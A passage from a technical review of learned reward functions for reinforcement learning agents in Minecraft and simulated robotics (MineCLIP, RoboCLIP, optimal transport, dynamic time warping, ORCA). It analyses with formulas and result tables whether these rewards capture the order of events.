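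The cancellation is exact only without discounting, and Fan and colleagues used γ = 0.99. The discounted return is

γ^{T−1}P_T − P₀ + (1 − γ)(P₁ + γP₂ + … + γ^{T−2}P_{T−1})

In an episode of 200 steps, the last score has a weight of about 0.14, and the 199 scores before it share the remaining 0.86. This weighting partly restores the higher reward that the raw score gives for reaching a high value early and keeping it, but it still doesn't give a higher reward for following the order named in the instruction.

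Fan and colleagues used DELTA only for the four creative tasks, because it did badly with moving animals. On Milk Cow, the agent succeeded in 64.5 percent of episodes with DIRECT, 7.6 percent with DELTA and 8.6 percent with the unprocessed probability. On Hunt Cow, it succeeded in 83.5 percent with DIRECT and none with the other two.

### Size as a measure of progress

Ding and colleagues noticed that MineCLIP's reward was similarly high whenever the target animal was in the picture, whatever the agent was doing. This suggests that even the attention version largely detects objects. They first tried to correct this with a motion encoder, which took pairs of frames at several intervals and compared the changes within each pair with the text.

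The final version of CLIP4MC, from 2024, replaces the motion encoder with a simpler idea, which is to use the size of the target in the image as a stand-in for progress. A cow that fills more of the picture is closer, and the agent has to get close to hunt it. During training, CLIP4MC sometimes treats a matching clip and text as a mismatch, and does so more often when the target is small:

P_swap = 0.5 × max(0, 1 − size/0.02)

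Size is the fraction of the image that the target fills. A cow covering 1 percent of the image gives a probability of 0.25, and one covering 2 percent or more gives a probability of zero. This teaches the model to give lower scores to distant targets. Over 5,000 steps of cow hunting, the correlation between the reward and a rescaled measure of the cow's size was 0.81 for CLIP4MC and 0.62 for the original MineCLIP.

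Ding and colleagues also retrained MineCLIP on a cleaner set of 640,000 clips to separate the effect of the data from that of the size rule. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over four runs. All agents also earned a bonus for success.

| Task | Original MineCLIP | Retrained MineCLIP | CLIP4MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 84.1 | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| Shear wool | 73.2 | 71.6 | 74.6 |
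| Combat a spider | 82.7 | 75.4 | 85.8 |
| Combat a zombie | 57.4 | 63.6 | 70.4 |
| Hunt a cow | 11.6 | 17.3 | 39.8 |
| Hunt a sheep | 28.5 | 33.0 | 45.9 |
| Hunt a pig | 1.5 | 14.1 | 30.6 |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0 | 15.3 | 26.1 |

The gains are largest in hunting, where the animal runs away after the first blow and the agent has to chase it. With the original MineCLIP, an agent meant to hunt a chicken tended to keep looking at the sky, apparently because the sky scored well. Ding and colleagues attribute this to poorly matched clips and transcripts in the original training data.

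However, size is a property of a single frame, so the improvement does not come from the order of frames. The rule also needs a target that exists from the start, which "dig a hole" lacks because the agent has to create the hole.

### Paying only for a new maximum

In *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023) used MineCLIP to train DECKARD, an agent that learns to collect and craft items. They compute a reward by averaging the MineCLIP score over the last 50 steps, subtracting 21, replacing negative results with zero and multiplying by 0.005. The agent receives this reward only when the score reaches a new maximum for the episode. It also receives a reward of 1 for obtaining the item.

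This reward depends on past scores because the agent receives it only when the score reaches a new maximum. Staring at a tree therefore brings no further reward once the score stops rising. The return also depends on the order of events, although in an arbitrary way. Suppose, ignoring the smoothing, that event A scores 6 points above the threshold and event B scores 4. If the agent does B first, both events set a new maximum and the total is 0.005 × (4 + 6) = 0.05. If it does A first, B adds nothing and the total is 0.03. The return is higher when the lower-scoring event comes first, which is the opposite of the effect of discounting. The wording of the instruction affects this only through the scores.

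DECKARD uses a language model, not this reward, to order its larger tasks. The model proposes which items the agent needs for which others, and the agent corrects the proposal through experience. The agent then learns a separate policy for each item it has to collect. When it practises mining cobblestone, for example, it starts with the wooden pickaxe already in hand, so MineCLIP only has to guide it through one stage. The game also enforces much of the sequence, since the agent cannot mine cobblestone without a pickaxe.

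### Comparing still images 16 steps apart

In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) returned to still images. They considered vision-language models less reliable with several frames or video than with single images, at least in complex scenes. Their method shows Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) two images from the agent's experience and asks which is closer to the goal. The answers are used to train two small networks. One gives a single image a score, called the absolute reward. The other compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier and gives a relative reward of 1 for progress toward the goal, −1 for movement away from it and 0 if the comparison is unclear. The agent receives the average of the two rewards.

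A comparison can express some goals that no score on single images can. In RingWorld, a simple test environment, the agent has to keep moving clockwise around a closed loop. If every clockwise step from position 1 to position n increased a score f, then

f(1) < f(2) < … < f(n) < f(1)

which is impossible. Taking differences does not help, because the changes in f over a full circle add up to zero. A network that compares two positions directly has no such restriction, since it can prefer each position to the one before it all the way round. In the experiment of Chen and colleagues, the agent learned the task with the relative reward and failed with the absolute one.

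They also tested four of the Minecraft tasks. The table gives the success rate in percent for the best saved policy, over three runs of five test episodes each. RL-VLM-F is an earlier method that learns a score for single images from the same kind of comparisons.

| Task | CLIP | MineCLIP | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat Spider | 59 | 11 | 53 | 85 |
| Milk Cow | 37 | 31 | 50 | 95 |
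| Shear Sheep | 40 | 20 | 47 | 70 |
| Hunt Cow | 2 | 9 | 29 | 52 |

These numbers do not show that still images make better rewards than clips. Chen and colleagues used MineCLIP's raw output as the only reward, although Fan and colleagues had already found that the unprocessed probability was a poor reward for the animal tasks. They also left out self-imitation, in which the agent copies its own best episodes. Ding and colleagues left it out too, but they used the same MineCLIP model with processed scores and a bonus for success, and their agent succeeded at milking in 84 percent of episodes, compared with 31 percent for Chen and colleagues. The ranking of the baselines also changes with the set-up. Ordinary CLIP never succeeded at any of these four tasks in the 2022 experiments, but it beat MineCLIP on three of them in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

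The results show that an agent can learn all four tasks without a video encoder, so attention's large lead over averaging on Milk Cow in 2022 does not mean that the task requires a model to process the order of frames. The relative reward depends on the order of its two images, since swapping them turns progress into regress, but it covers only 16 steps. If there are at least 16 neutral frames before, between and after the milking and the shearing, each event is compared only with neutral frames. Swapping the two events then leaves the set of comparisons unchanged, so the undiscounted return is again the same for both orders.

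## RoboCLIP: comparing a whole episode with a description or a demonstration

A reward that covers the whole episode can relate events however far apart they are. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained simulated robot arms with a reward that compares a video of the entire attempt with a sentence or a single video demonstration of the task.

### One score per episode

An episode lasts 128 steps. RoboCLIP stores the camera images, keeps 32 of them and passes these to S3D, a video network trained on HowTo100M, a collection of narrated how-to videos from YouTube. S3D turns the 32 frames into one embedding, z_v. The task has an embedding too, z_d, which comes from the text encoder if the task is a sentence and from the video encoder if it is a demonstration. The reward is

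r_t = 0 for t < T, and r_T = z_d · z_v

This is the dot product, which is cosine similarity without the division by the vectors' lengths. A standard algorithm, PPO, then trains the policy to increase it.

S3D processes all 32 frames together, rather than adding up scores for separate frames or windows, so the reward formula can give different scores to different orders of the same events. Suppose an embedding had three entries. The first is 1 if a fork lands in the sink, the second is 1 if the tap opens, and the third is 1 if the fork lands first and −1 if the tap opens first. A correct demonstration has the embedding (1, 1, 1). An episode in the right order scores 3 against it, and one in the wrong order scores 1. If the encoder does not register order, the third entry is always 0 and both episodes score 2.

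Discounting, which broke such ties arbitrarily in the earlier systems, has no effect here. All episodes have the same length, so it multiplies every final reward by the same factor.

Keeping 32 of 128 frames leaves about four steps between kept frames, so only a very quick event could be missed. In an episode of 1,280 steps, the 32 frames would be 40 steps apart.

### Single skills from a sentence or a film

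HowTo100M contains no footage of robot arms handling objects, so Sontakke and colleagues first checked whether S3D's scores were informative in Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. They collected ten videos per task, some more successful than others, and correlated the simulator's reward with S3D's score for each task description. For each task, the correct description gave the highest correlation. Much of this may come from S3D recognising the right object.

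They then trained agents on nine combinations of task and instruction:

| Instruction | Tasks |
|---|---|
| A sentence, such as "robot closing green drawer" | Close a drawer, close a door, press a button |
| One film of the robot in the same simulated kitchen | Move a kettle, open a sliding cabinet, open a hinged cabinet |
| An animation of a hand, or a film of a person opening a fridge | Press a button, open a drawer, open a door |

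RoboCLIP compares its method with GAIL and AIRL, which also learn a reward from demonstrations. GAIL trains a classifier to estimate whether a state comes from the demonstration or from the agent, and rewards the agent for states that resemble the demonstration. Both GAIL and AIRL received one demonstration per task, as exact simulator states instead of video.

When given a written description of the task, RoboCLIP agents earned more than twice as much task reward as the other agents and could complete the tasks before any training on the simulator's own reward. In the kitchen environment, they learned all three tasks from one video per task, while the GAIL and AIRL agents mostly failed to touch the objects. When the videos showed hands and people, GAIL and AIRL did two to three times worse than RoboCLIP.

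The comparison with GAIL and AIRL is less one-sided than it looks, because those methods normally need several demonstrations. Sontakke and colleagues also used the simulator's reward to pick the best saved RoboCLIP policy, and a robot outside a simulator would not have that reward. On harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee mug or opening a tap, the arm sometimes approached the object but did not finish the task. After further training on one demonstration that included the robot's actions, the arm completed these tasks.

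RoboCLIP also edits an instruction by adding and subtracting embeddings. It takes the embedding of a video of a robot pushing a button, subtracts the embedding of "red button" and adds that of "green drawer". An agent trained to match the result closed the drawer better than one trained on a sentence alone, which suggests that the embedding partly separates the action from the object.

Each of these tasks is a single skill that moves one object. None requires two named events in a particular order, so success on them cannot show whether the reward would teach an agent to follow such an order.

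### Copied arcs and twists

The kitchen experiments show that the reward depends on more than the final position of the object. In the demonstration for the sliding cabinet, the arm swings in a wide arc. The trained arm swung in a similar arc, missed the cabinet the first time, and then adjusted to reach the handle. The demonstration for the hinged cabinet includes a showy twist of the wrist. The trained arm copied the twist, missed the handle, and pushed the door open near its hinge. The simulator's measure of success ignores the style of movement, so the arm must have learned these movements from S3D's score.

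However, a reward that ignores the order of the frames could produce the same result. If the reward averaged the frames of an arm swinging through an arc, it would still favour episodes in which the arm visits the points along that arc, and an arm that moves continuously has to trace something like the arc to visit them. One could test this by training a second robot on the same film played backwards or with its frames shuffled. If that robot learned the same movement, the order of the frames would have contributed nothing.

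Sontakke and colleagues tried replacing S3D with ordinary CLIP, which compared only the last frame of the episode with a sentence. This gave the agent no useful signal, and they suggest this is because CLIP lacks information about motion. But the replacement also changed the number of frames from 32 to one, the model's training data, and the task specification, which was a sentence instead of the video used for the kitchen agents. Averaging CLIP's embeddings of the same 32 frames would have been a closer comparison.

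Using several demonstrations worked less well than using one. The algebra offers an explanation, because adding up the scores for two demonstrations is the same as scoring against the sum of their embeddings:

z₁ · z_v + z₂ · z_v = (z₁ + z₂) · z_v

As Sontakke and colleagues point out, such a blend need not be the embedding of any successful episode. If a film of an arc to the left has the embedding (1, 1) and a film of an arc to the right has (1, −1), their sum is (2, 0), which is equally similar to both. Adding the embeddings of two films that show the same events in opposite orders would cancel out the difference in order in the same way.

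RoboCLIP's ability to reward copying a demonstration's style makes it attractive for process goals, but it would struggle with "stir the sauce slowly". S3D receives a demonstration as 32 frames, however long the original video was. A cook who makes eight stirs in 40 seconds and one who makes eight in 20 seconds produce almost the same 32 frames. The robot could therefore match the slower cook's video closely while stirring twice as fast.

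### What S3D's filters detect

Xie, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Spatiotemporal Feature Learning*, designed S3D to classify short videos with little computation. Its predecessor, I3D, uses filters that cover space and time together. S3D splits each such filter into one that works within frames, followed by one that works across them.

A typical time filter combines the values at three neighbouring time steps. If its weights are −1, 0 and 1, it subtracts the earliest value from the latest. For a drawer that is 1, 2 and then 3 centimetres open, the result is 3 − 1 = 2, and for the same drawer closing, the result is 1 − 3 = −2. A network with such filters can therefore distinguish opening from closing.

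S3D also shortens the film as it processes it. Miech, Laptev and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Learning of Visual Representations from Uncurated Instructional Videos*, describe the training on HowTo100M. By the last block of their network, the 32 frames have shrunk to four time positions, each of which corresponds to about 32 steps of a RoboCLIP episode. If u₁ to u₄ are the features at these positions, averaged over the picture, and W is a final table of weights, the embedding is

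z_v = W · (u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄)/4

Suppose a drawer opens in the first quarter of an episode and closes in the last. u₁ encodes the opening and u₄ encodes the closing. If the drawer instead starts open, closes first and opens later, u₁ and u₄ swap values and the average does not change. Averaging preserves information about short movements but loses the order of distant events, unless earlier filters have already combined the positions.

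They can, because the last two blocks contain filters three positions wide, and two of these in a row are enough for the middle positions to draw on all four. S3D could therefore compute something like the third entry in the fork example, "fork before tap", and that entry would still be present after averaging. Whether it learns this depends on the training.

Xie and colleagues measured how much training matters by playing test videos backwards to I3D and to a version whose filters cover only the picture, not time. They trained both networks on two collections. Kinetics has 400 classes of human activity. Something-something has 174 small actions, including pushing an object left to right and pushing it right to left. The table gives the percentage of videos classified correctly.

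| Network and collection | Forwards | Backwards |
|---|---|---|
| I3D, Kinetics | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| I3D, Something-something | 45.8 | 15.2 |
| Picture filters only, Kinetics | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| Picture filters only, Something-something | 34.4 | 35.2 |

The same design did not use direction when the labels did not require it, but relied on it heavily when they did. S3D was slightly more accurate than I3D on both collections, at 72.2 and 47.3 percent, but Xie and colleagues did not report its accuracy on reversed videos. The Something-something videos last two to six seconds and show one action each, so the large drop in accuracy when they were reversed shows that the network uses the direction of a single movement, not that it can detect which of two separate events came first.

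### What the narrations teach

Training on HowTo100M does little to teach a network the order of events. Miech and colleagues used 3.2-second clips, which will often show only part of one step of a recipe or repair. As in MineCLIP's training, the negatives came from other clips, not from reordered narrations.

By an earlier estimate, about half of the narrations do not match their clips, because people often talk about a step before or after they do it. Miech and colleagues therefore treated the five narrations nearest in time as possible matches for each clip. This improved the results, but as a result a clip of one step can count as a match for a description of the step before or after.

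The text encoder loses word order completely. It turns each word into a list of 2,048 numbers and then keeps only the largest value in each place across all the words. Compare these two instructions:

- "Put the fork in the sink, then turn on the water."
- "Turn on the water, then put the fork in the sink."

The two instructions contain the same words, so they have the same embedding, and RoboCLIP gives any given episode the same reward under both. S3D's video encoder might happen to give one order a higher score, but that order would then score higher whichever instruction the robot received. Using "before" in one instruction and "after" in the other produces different embeddings, but only because the words differ. "The fork before the water" and "the water before the fork" still have identical embeddings.

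Miech and colleagues also tried text encoders that process word order, and these did worse on average. When searching for a cooking clip from its description, the simple encoder put the right clip in the first ten results 35.0 percent of the time, compared with 26.7 percent for a transformer. They concluded that matching the main keywords is usually enough. That may be true for finding videos, but the text version of RoboCLIP can't be used for a goal like the fork task, because the simple encoder ignores word order. A demonstration does not pass through the text encoder, so its embedding can still depend on the order of events.

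### Tests by later researchers

No published study appears to have run a swapped-order test on RoboCLIP's reward or checked how its score for a video of a drawer changes when the video plays backwards.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, came closest, with rewards built on CLIP and on a video-text encoder named X-CLIP. They fine-tuned the encoders on recordings from three computer games, then joined the recordings in pairs and did the same with their instructions. The scores stayed high when they swapped the two recordings but not the instructions, removed one of the recordings, or played a recording backwards. This happened even though the fine-tuning had used similar altered pairs as negatives. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) later found that shuffling frames made almost no difference to the scores of an encoder also named X-CLIP.

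Huang and colleagues also measured how a reward that ignores the order of events affects training. They calculated rewards from the game's coordinates in the first rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, which rules out vision errors. All agents in the table received a bonus for exploring.

| Additional reward | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| For each instruction, in the right order only | 100% |
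| For each instruction, in any order | 16.7% |

An agent that followed all the instructions correctly would still have received the maximum order-blind reward. But the agents got stuck repeating actions that earned some reward without leading to the exit. RoboCLIP gives its reward only once, at the end of the episode, so its agents need not get stuck in this way. Still, the result shows that an order-blind reward can do more harm than leaving the order to chance.

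RoboCLIP has also done badly on tasks that do not depend on order. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested RoboCLIP's text version on opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole. It did worse than the paper's own method, which uses a vision-language model to compare two still images. Since still images were enough for these tasks, a failure to register order cannot explain the gap. Wang and colleagues attribute it to noisy scores, which they consider a general problem with contrastively trained models.

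In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) tested the demonstration version on four harder Meta-World tasks, such as fitting a nut over a peg and pulling an object with a stick. The RoboCLIP agents never succeeded at any of these tasks. Agents that received the simulator's success signal, also only at the end of each episode, reached peak success rates of about 60 to 80 percent, so the late reward alone does not explain the failure. Some agents succeeded when a newer vision-language model judged from the video whether the task was complete, and they did better still when three demonstrations were used to refine the wording of the instruction.

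One possible cause is that an attempt to fit the nut looks much the same whether or not the nut ends up on the peg. To address this kind of confusion, *Video-Language Critic* (2024), a later reward model, suggests using failed attempts in similar scenes as training examples, so that the model learns to judge whether the task was completed and not just whether the right objects are present.

### A policy without memory

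Even a reward that measures the order of events perfectly may not be enough for RoboCLIP to learn some ordered goals. Its policy chooses each action from the current state of the simulator, but some ordered goals require different actions in the same state, depending on which events have already happened.

Suppose that a gripper starts midway between a red block and a blue one. It should touch the red block, return to the middle and then touch the blue block. Touching a block does not move it, so the state is the same on both visits to the middle. If the policy always goes to the red block from there, it never reaches the blue one. If it chooses red with probability p each time, it gets the order right with probability

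p(1 − p)

which is at most 1/4, when p is one half. No reward can raise this figure, because the limit comes from what the policy receives as input. A clock would help if the visits always happened at predictable times.

The difficulty does not arise when the first event leaves a lasting change in the state. For example, a robot that has to open a cabinet and then move a kettle can check whether the cabinet is open. The difficulty also rarely arises in RoboCLIP's experiments, because a single swing or push seldom returns the arm to an earlier state from which it must now take a different next step.

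Theorists have described the problem in general terms. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) considers rewards for whole episodes and notes that the best policy may then have to depend on the history. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024) proves a related result about paying an agent to act. In some problems, a payment policy that depends on the history achieves strictly more than any policy based only on the current state and the time, because such a policy cannot account for how the agent reached that state.

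*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the policy everything the agent has observed and done so far. This is the most general solution, but the input grows with every step. A summary can be enough. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (2021), where the agent also receives a single verdict at the end, the policy uses the current state and three numbers that summarise the episode so far. The gripper can succeed every time with a summary of only one bit, which records whether it has touched the red block.

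## Matching a demonstration frame by frame: optimal transport and ordered coverage

RoboCLIP reduces each video to one embedding before comparing them. Another common kind of demonstration matching pairs individual frames of the agent's episode with frames of the demonstration, and gives more reward the more alike the paired frames are. The agent receives a reward at every step. Which pairs the method allows determines whether the order of events affects this reward.

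### Optimal transport

Most of these methods choose the pairs by optimal transport. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to reshaping one pile of sand into another with the least effort, where effort depends on how much sand moves and how far. If the agent's episode has T frames and the demonstration has M, each agent frame holds 1/T of the sand and each demonstration frame has room for 1/M. Let c(i, j) be the cost of pairing agent frame i with demonstration frame j, and μ(i, j) the amount of sand that moves between them. The optimal transport cost is

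OT = min over μ of Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j) μ(i, j)

where no μ(i, j) is negative, the amounts leaving each agent frame add up to 1/T, and the amounts arriving at each demonstration frame add up to 1/M. The cost c is often 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two frames' embeddings. In *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe how the best plan, μ*, becomes a reward for step i:

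rᵢ = −Σⱼ c(i, j) μ*(i, j)

Suppose the demonstration shows A, B, C and the agent does C, B, A. Let the distance between two frames be 0 if they are identical and 1 if they differ. The optimal plan pairs the agent's first frame with the demonstration's third, the second with the second, and the third with the first. The total distance is 0, the same as for an agent that does A, B, C. Discounting cannot distinguish the two episodes, because every step earns a reward of 0 in both.

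*Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar counterexample on a grid. An agent that moves clockwise and visits the demonstrated squares in the right order earns the same reward as one that moves anticlockwise and visits them in reverse.

Unlike single-frame scores, optimal transport does not favour holding one good pose. An agent that produces the frames A, A, A can pair only one of them with the demonstration's A. The other two must be paired with different frames, and each adds 1/3 to the transport cost, for a total of 2/3. The reward therefore favours spending the same share of time on each frame as the demonstration does, in any order.

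Some methods in Zhu and colleagues' survey match pairs of consecutive frames instead of single frames. This separates A, B, C from C, B, A, because the first contains the steps A→B and B→C and the second contains C→B and B→A. But when neutral frames (N) surround the events, the sequences N, A, N, B, N and N, B, N, A, N contain the same four steps (N→A, A→N, N→B and B→N), so the cost of matching them is 0 again. MineCLIP's windows fail to separate the two orders for the same reason.

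### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping, which Sakoe and Chiba developed for recognising spoken words in the 1970s, does respect order. It finds the cheapest path through the table of frame pairs. As *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) sets out, the path has to start with the two first frames and end with the two last ones. It never goes back, and it advances by at most one frame at a time in either sequence. The cost D(i, j) of the best path up to a pair is

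D(i, j) = c(i, j) + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}

For the agent that does C, B, A, the path has to pair C with A at the start and A with C at the end, so the cost is 2. The agent that does A, B, C still has a cost of 0.

A path may pair one demonstration frame with any number of agent frames. This accommodates a slower robot, but it also allows the robot to linger. For example, suppose a robot moves one square per step along a corridor, the demonstration has frames at squares 0, 4 and 8, and the cost is the distance between paired positions. After reaching square 4, a robot that continues to square 8 passes squares 5, 6 and 7, at a cost of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. A robot that stays on square 4 has zero cost until its last frame, which the path must pair with square 8, at a cost of 4. The totals are equal, but discounting favours the robot that stays because its cost comes later. If the demonstration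 frames are six squares apart, staying has a cost of 6 and continuing has a cost of 9. Huey and colleagues prove the same point with a grid agent that gets stuck at the second of its subgoals, their term for the demonstration frames.

An episode that skips a step can also score better than one that completes every step. With the demonstration A, B, C, the episode A N B N C has an alignment cost of 2, because neither neutral frame N resembles anything in the demonstration. The episode A C C C C leaves out B but has a cost of only 1, because the path has to pair B with a mismatched frame only once. Including the neutral frames in the demonstration would remove this advantage, so the problem is worst when the demonstration is much faster than the robot.

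One remedy is to reward the result separately. *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* (2025) subtracts a multiple of the warping distance from a reward for touching a target, so a simulated animal that stops halfway does not get the touch reward.

### Matching only nearby times

Fu and colleagues keep optimal transport but forbid pairs that lie far apart in time. Their method, TemporalOT, allows agent frame i to match demonstration frame j only if

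|i − j| ≤ k

with k = 10 in their main experiments. It also smooths the cost by averaging it over three consecutive frames. In the three-frame example, k = 1 is enough to raise the cost of C, B, A from 0 to 2/3.

The restriction enforces the order of events only when they are far enough apart. If two one-frame events are five frames apart, with identical neutral frames around them, an agent that swaps them still gets a perfect match, because each event is only five frames from its place in the demonstration. Averaging over three frames does not change this.

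TemporalOT did well when the robot and the demonstration moved at the same speed. Fu and colleagues trained robot arms on nine Meta-World tasks, with two demonstration videos per task. TemporalOT's average success rate was 61.1 percent, compared with 35.5 percent for ordinary optimal transport with the same discount factor. On Stick-push, where the arm has to pick up a stick and push a bottle with it, the rates were 97.6 and 48.8 percent. Limiting the matches helps here, even though the task largely fixes the order, because it keeps late-stage frames from influencing the reward for an early stage.

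To test different speeds, Fu and colleagues kept only every second, third or fourth frame of the demonstration. Success on the Basketball task fell from 94.4 percent to 91.8, 77.2 and 43.8 percent. They point out that a shortened video may also lack important frames, so the drop is not entirely due to the time limit.

A constant difference in speed is easy to correct by stretching the band of allowed pairs, as Huey and colleagues did in their version of TemporalOT. Uneven speed is harder to correct because optimal transport assigns every demonstration frame an equal share of the agent's time. If a door opens quickly in the demonstration, taking up only a tenth of the frames, the agent loses reward when it spends more than a tenth of its time opening the door. Huey and colleagues found that any unevenness sharply worsened TemporalOT's results. Missing frames cannot fully explain this, because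 pauses also worsened them, and pauses add frames to the demonstration without removing any.

### ORCA, step by step

Huey and colleagues proposed a reward that depends on how much of the demonstration the agent has covered in order, at whatever speed. They named it ORCA, for ordered coverage alignment. It takes three steps:

1. For each agent frame t and demonstration frame j, compute P(t, j) = exp(−λ d(t, j)), where d is the distance between the two frames and λ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. P is 1 for identical frames.
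2. Compute the coverage C(t, j), which estimates the probability that the agent has matched demonstration frames 1 to j in order by time t:
   C(t, j) = max{C(t−1, j), C(t, j−1) × P(t, j)}
3. Give the reward r_t = C(t, M−1) × P(t, M), where M is the last demonstration frame.

The first term in the maximum preserves the coverage the agent has already achieved. The second gives credit for matching frame j only to the extent that the agent has covered the earlier frames. For the first demonstration frame, C is the best match so far. The reward uses P(t, M) rather than C(t, M), so the agent has to remain in the final state to keep receiving reward.

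For the demonstration A, B, C, let P be 1 for identical frames and 0.1 for different ones.

| Agent's frames | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.11 |
| C B A | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| A B B | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| A C C | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.21 |

The right order now earns a much higher reward than the reverse order, and a higher reward than lingering in B or skipping it. A pause in the demonstration does no harm, because one agent frame can cover several identical demonstration frames at once.

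ORCA can also express part of a counting goal. Suppose a demonstration shows a doorbell ringing twice, with a neutral frame before, between and after the rings. With the same values of P, an agent that rings once and waits earns 0.1 per step, while one that rings twice and waits earns 1. An agent that rings five times also earns 1 per step once it stops, because further rings do not reduce the coverage. The reward therefore encourages ringing at least twice, rather than exactly twice. ORCA also does not penalise a forbidden event on the way, such as carrying the kettle over the cat, except through any time the event wastes. Optimal transport would penalise such a frame slightly, because it has to match every agent frame to some part of the demonstration.

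### Experiments with uneven demonstrations

Huey and colleagues trained agents on ten Meta-World tasks from one video per task. To make an unevenly paced version of each video, they kept the first fifth at its original speed and made the rest five to ten times faster. They also trained a simulated humanoid to move its arms into four positions while standing, using ten-frame demonstrations that interpolate between the first pose and the last.

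The table gives average returns. In Meta-World, the return is the number of steps at which the task is solved, divided by the expert's number. For the humanoid, it is the number of successful steps out of 120. "Threshold" is a hand-written rule that moves on to the next demonstration frame when the current one is similar enough.

| Reward | Meta-World, even speed | Meta-World, uneven speed | Humanoid |
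|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCLIP | 0.05 | Failed on every task | 11.9 |
| Threshold | 0.26 | 0.16 | 10.4 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0.21 | 0.01 | 5.1 |
| Optimal transport | 0.47 | 0.04 | 14.7 |
| TemporalOT | 0.43 | 0.11 | 6.6 |
| ORCA only | 0.33 | 0.49 | 62.7 |
| TemporalOT, then ORCA | 0.57 | 0.50 | 43.3 |

ORCA's lead is large when demonstrations are uneven. The abstract reports a 6.6-fold improvement on the humanoid over the best frame-matching method, but that figure comes from comparing ORCA's 43.3 with TemporalOT's 6.6. Ordinary optimal transport did better than TemporalOT, reaching 14.7, so the improvement is about threefold, or fourfold for ORCA without TemporalOT training.

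The experiments provide more evidence about timing and missed steps than about order. In most of the Meta-World tasks, physics largely determines the order of the steps. This may be why ordinary optimal transport, which ignores order, did about as well as TemporalOT when the speeds matched. The humanoid tasks each consist of a single movement. Only the small grid examples include two equally possible orders, so nobody has yet shown that ORCA can train a robot to put the fork in the sink before turning on the tap.

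Standard image encoders gave such noisy distances between frames of the humanoid that Huey and colleagues instead trained a network to predict its joint positions from each image and compared those. They also added a reward for staying upright. In all the experiments, the policy received the simulator's state, and in Meta-World it also received the fraction of the episode that had passed. The policy had no record of which subgoals it had covered, so it could still have trouble when the gripper had to do different things in the same place.

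### Why ORCA can still skip a step

ORCA alone scored 0 on Stick-push with even-speed demonstrations, while training first with TemporalOT raised the score to 0.48. Without this first stage, the arm pushed the bottle directly and never picked up the stick. According to Huey and colleagues, the arm starts close to the stick, so it already gets partial credit for the early frames.

They had proved that ORCA gives a higher reward for covering a missed subgoal, but the proof compares two episodes that are otherwise identical. In practice, covering a subgoal takes time. Suppose the robot has done A, and can either go straight to C or first spend k neutral frames getting to B. Let every mismatch multiply the reward by p. A robot that skips B and stays in C earns p at every step. One that goes to B first earns p² for k steps, then p once, and then 1 for the rest of the episode. If the episode is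 long, going to B has the higher return only when

γᵏ > p/(γ + p)

Huey and colleagues used λ = 1 and, in Meta-World, γ = 0.9. If different frames of the same scene have a distance of 0.1, p is about 0.90, and the detour is worthwhile only if k is at most 6. Raising λ until p is 0.1 would raise that limit to 21 frames, but the robot would receive very little reward until it had nearly finished. Training first with TemporalOT helps because it makes the robot spend time on every stage, but it can also waste training time. On the humanoid's arms-out task, where TemporalOT hardly ever succeeded, ORCA scored 72.7 alone and 8.5 after training with TemporalOT first.

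In *TimeRewarder*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that ORCA's maximum lets an agent skip frames without a penalty, and that multiplying many scores penalises long tasks. For example, if each of 50 demonstration frames matches at 0.95, the product is only 0.08. In their tests, ORCA could beat a version of optimal transport with an adjustable discount factor, but ORCA's results varied widely between tasks. TemporalOT hardly ever succeeded, which they attribute to the varied starting positions of the robot and the objects. Optimal transport can rely on superficial resemblance when an episode starts much like the demonstration, but not when starting positions vary more widely. Their method learns a progress score from 100 videos per task, whereas ORCA is designed for a single video.

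### Newer uses of alignment

No single successor has emerged in recent work. *FOCUS* (Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated walkers by comparing a short window of the agent's movement with several randomly chosen segments of the demonstration and giving the most weight to the closest. This suits walking, where the agent may be half a stride ahead of the recording. When the comparison started half a stride out of phase, adding seven alternative segments reduced the average timing error to between a third and a fifth of its previous value. But the method matches each window without regard to earlier matches, so a robot could match every segment of a recipe well while performing the steps in the wrong order. Cândido Ramos and colleagues state that the weighting does not guarantee a good alignment of the whole episode.

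*HOST* (2026) uses ordered alignment without a reward. It finds which part of a robot's recorded movement corresponds to each part of a human video, and the policy learns from these pairs directly.

### Required and incidental order

All the methods that respect order treat the demonstrated order as correct, but a demonstration doesn't show which parts of its order matter. *TaPeR* (Röfer, Stepanova and Valada, 2026) gives the example of assembling an electronic device. The battery and the circuit board can go in in either order, but both have to be in place before the enclosure closes. A video of someone who starts with the battery shows both of these required orderings, but it also shows the battery going in before the board, which isn't required.

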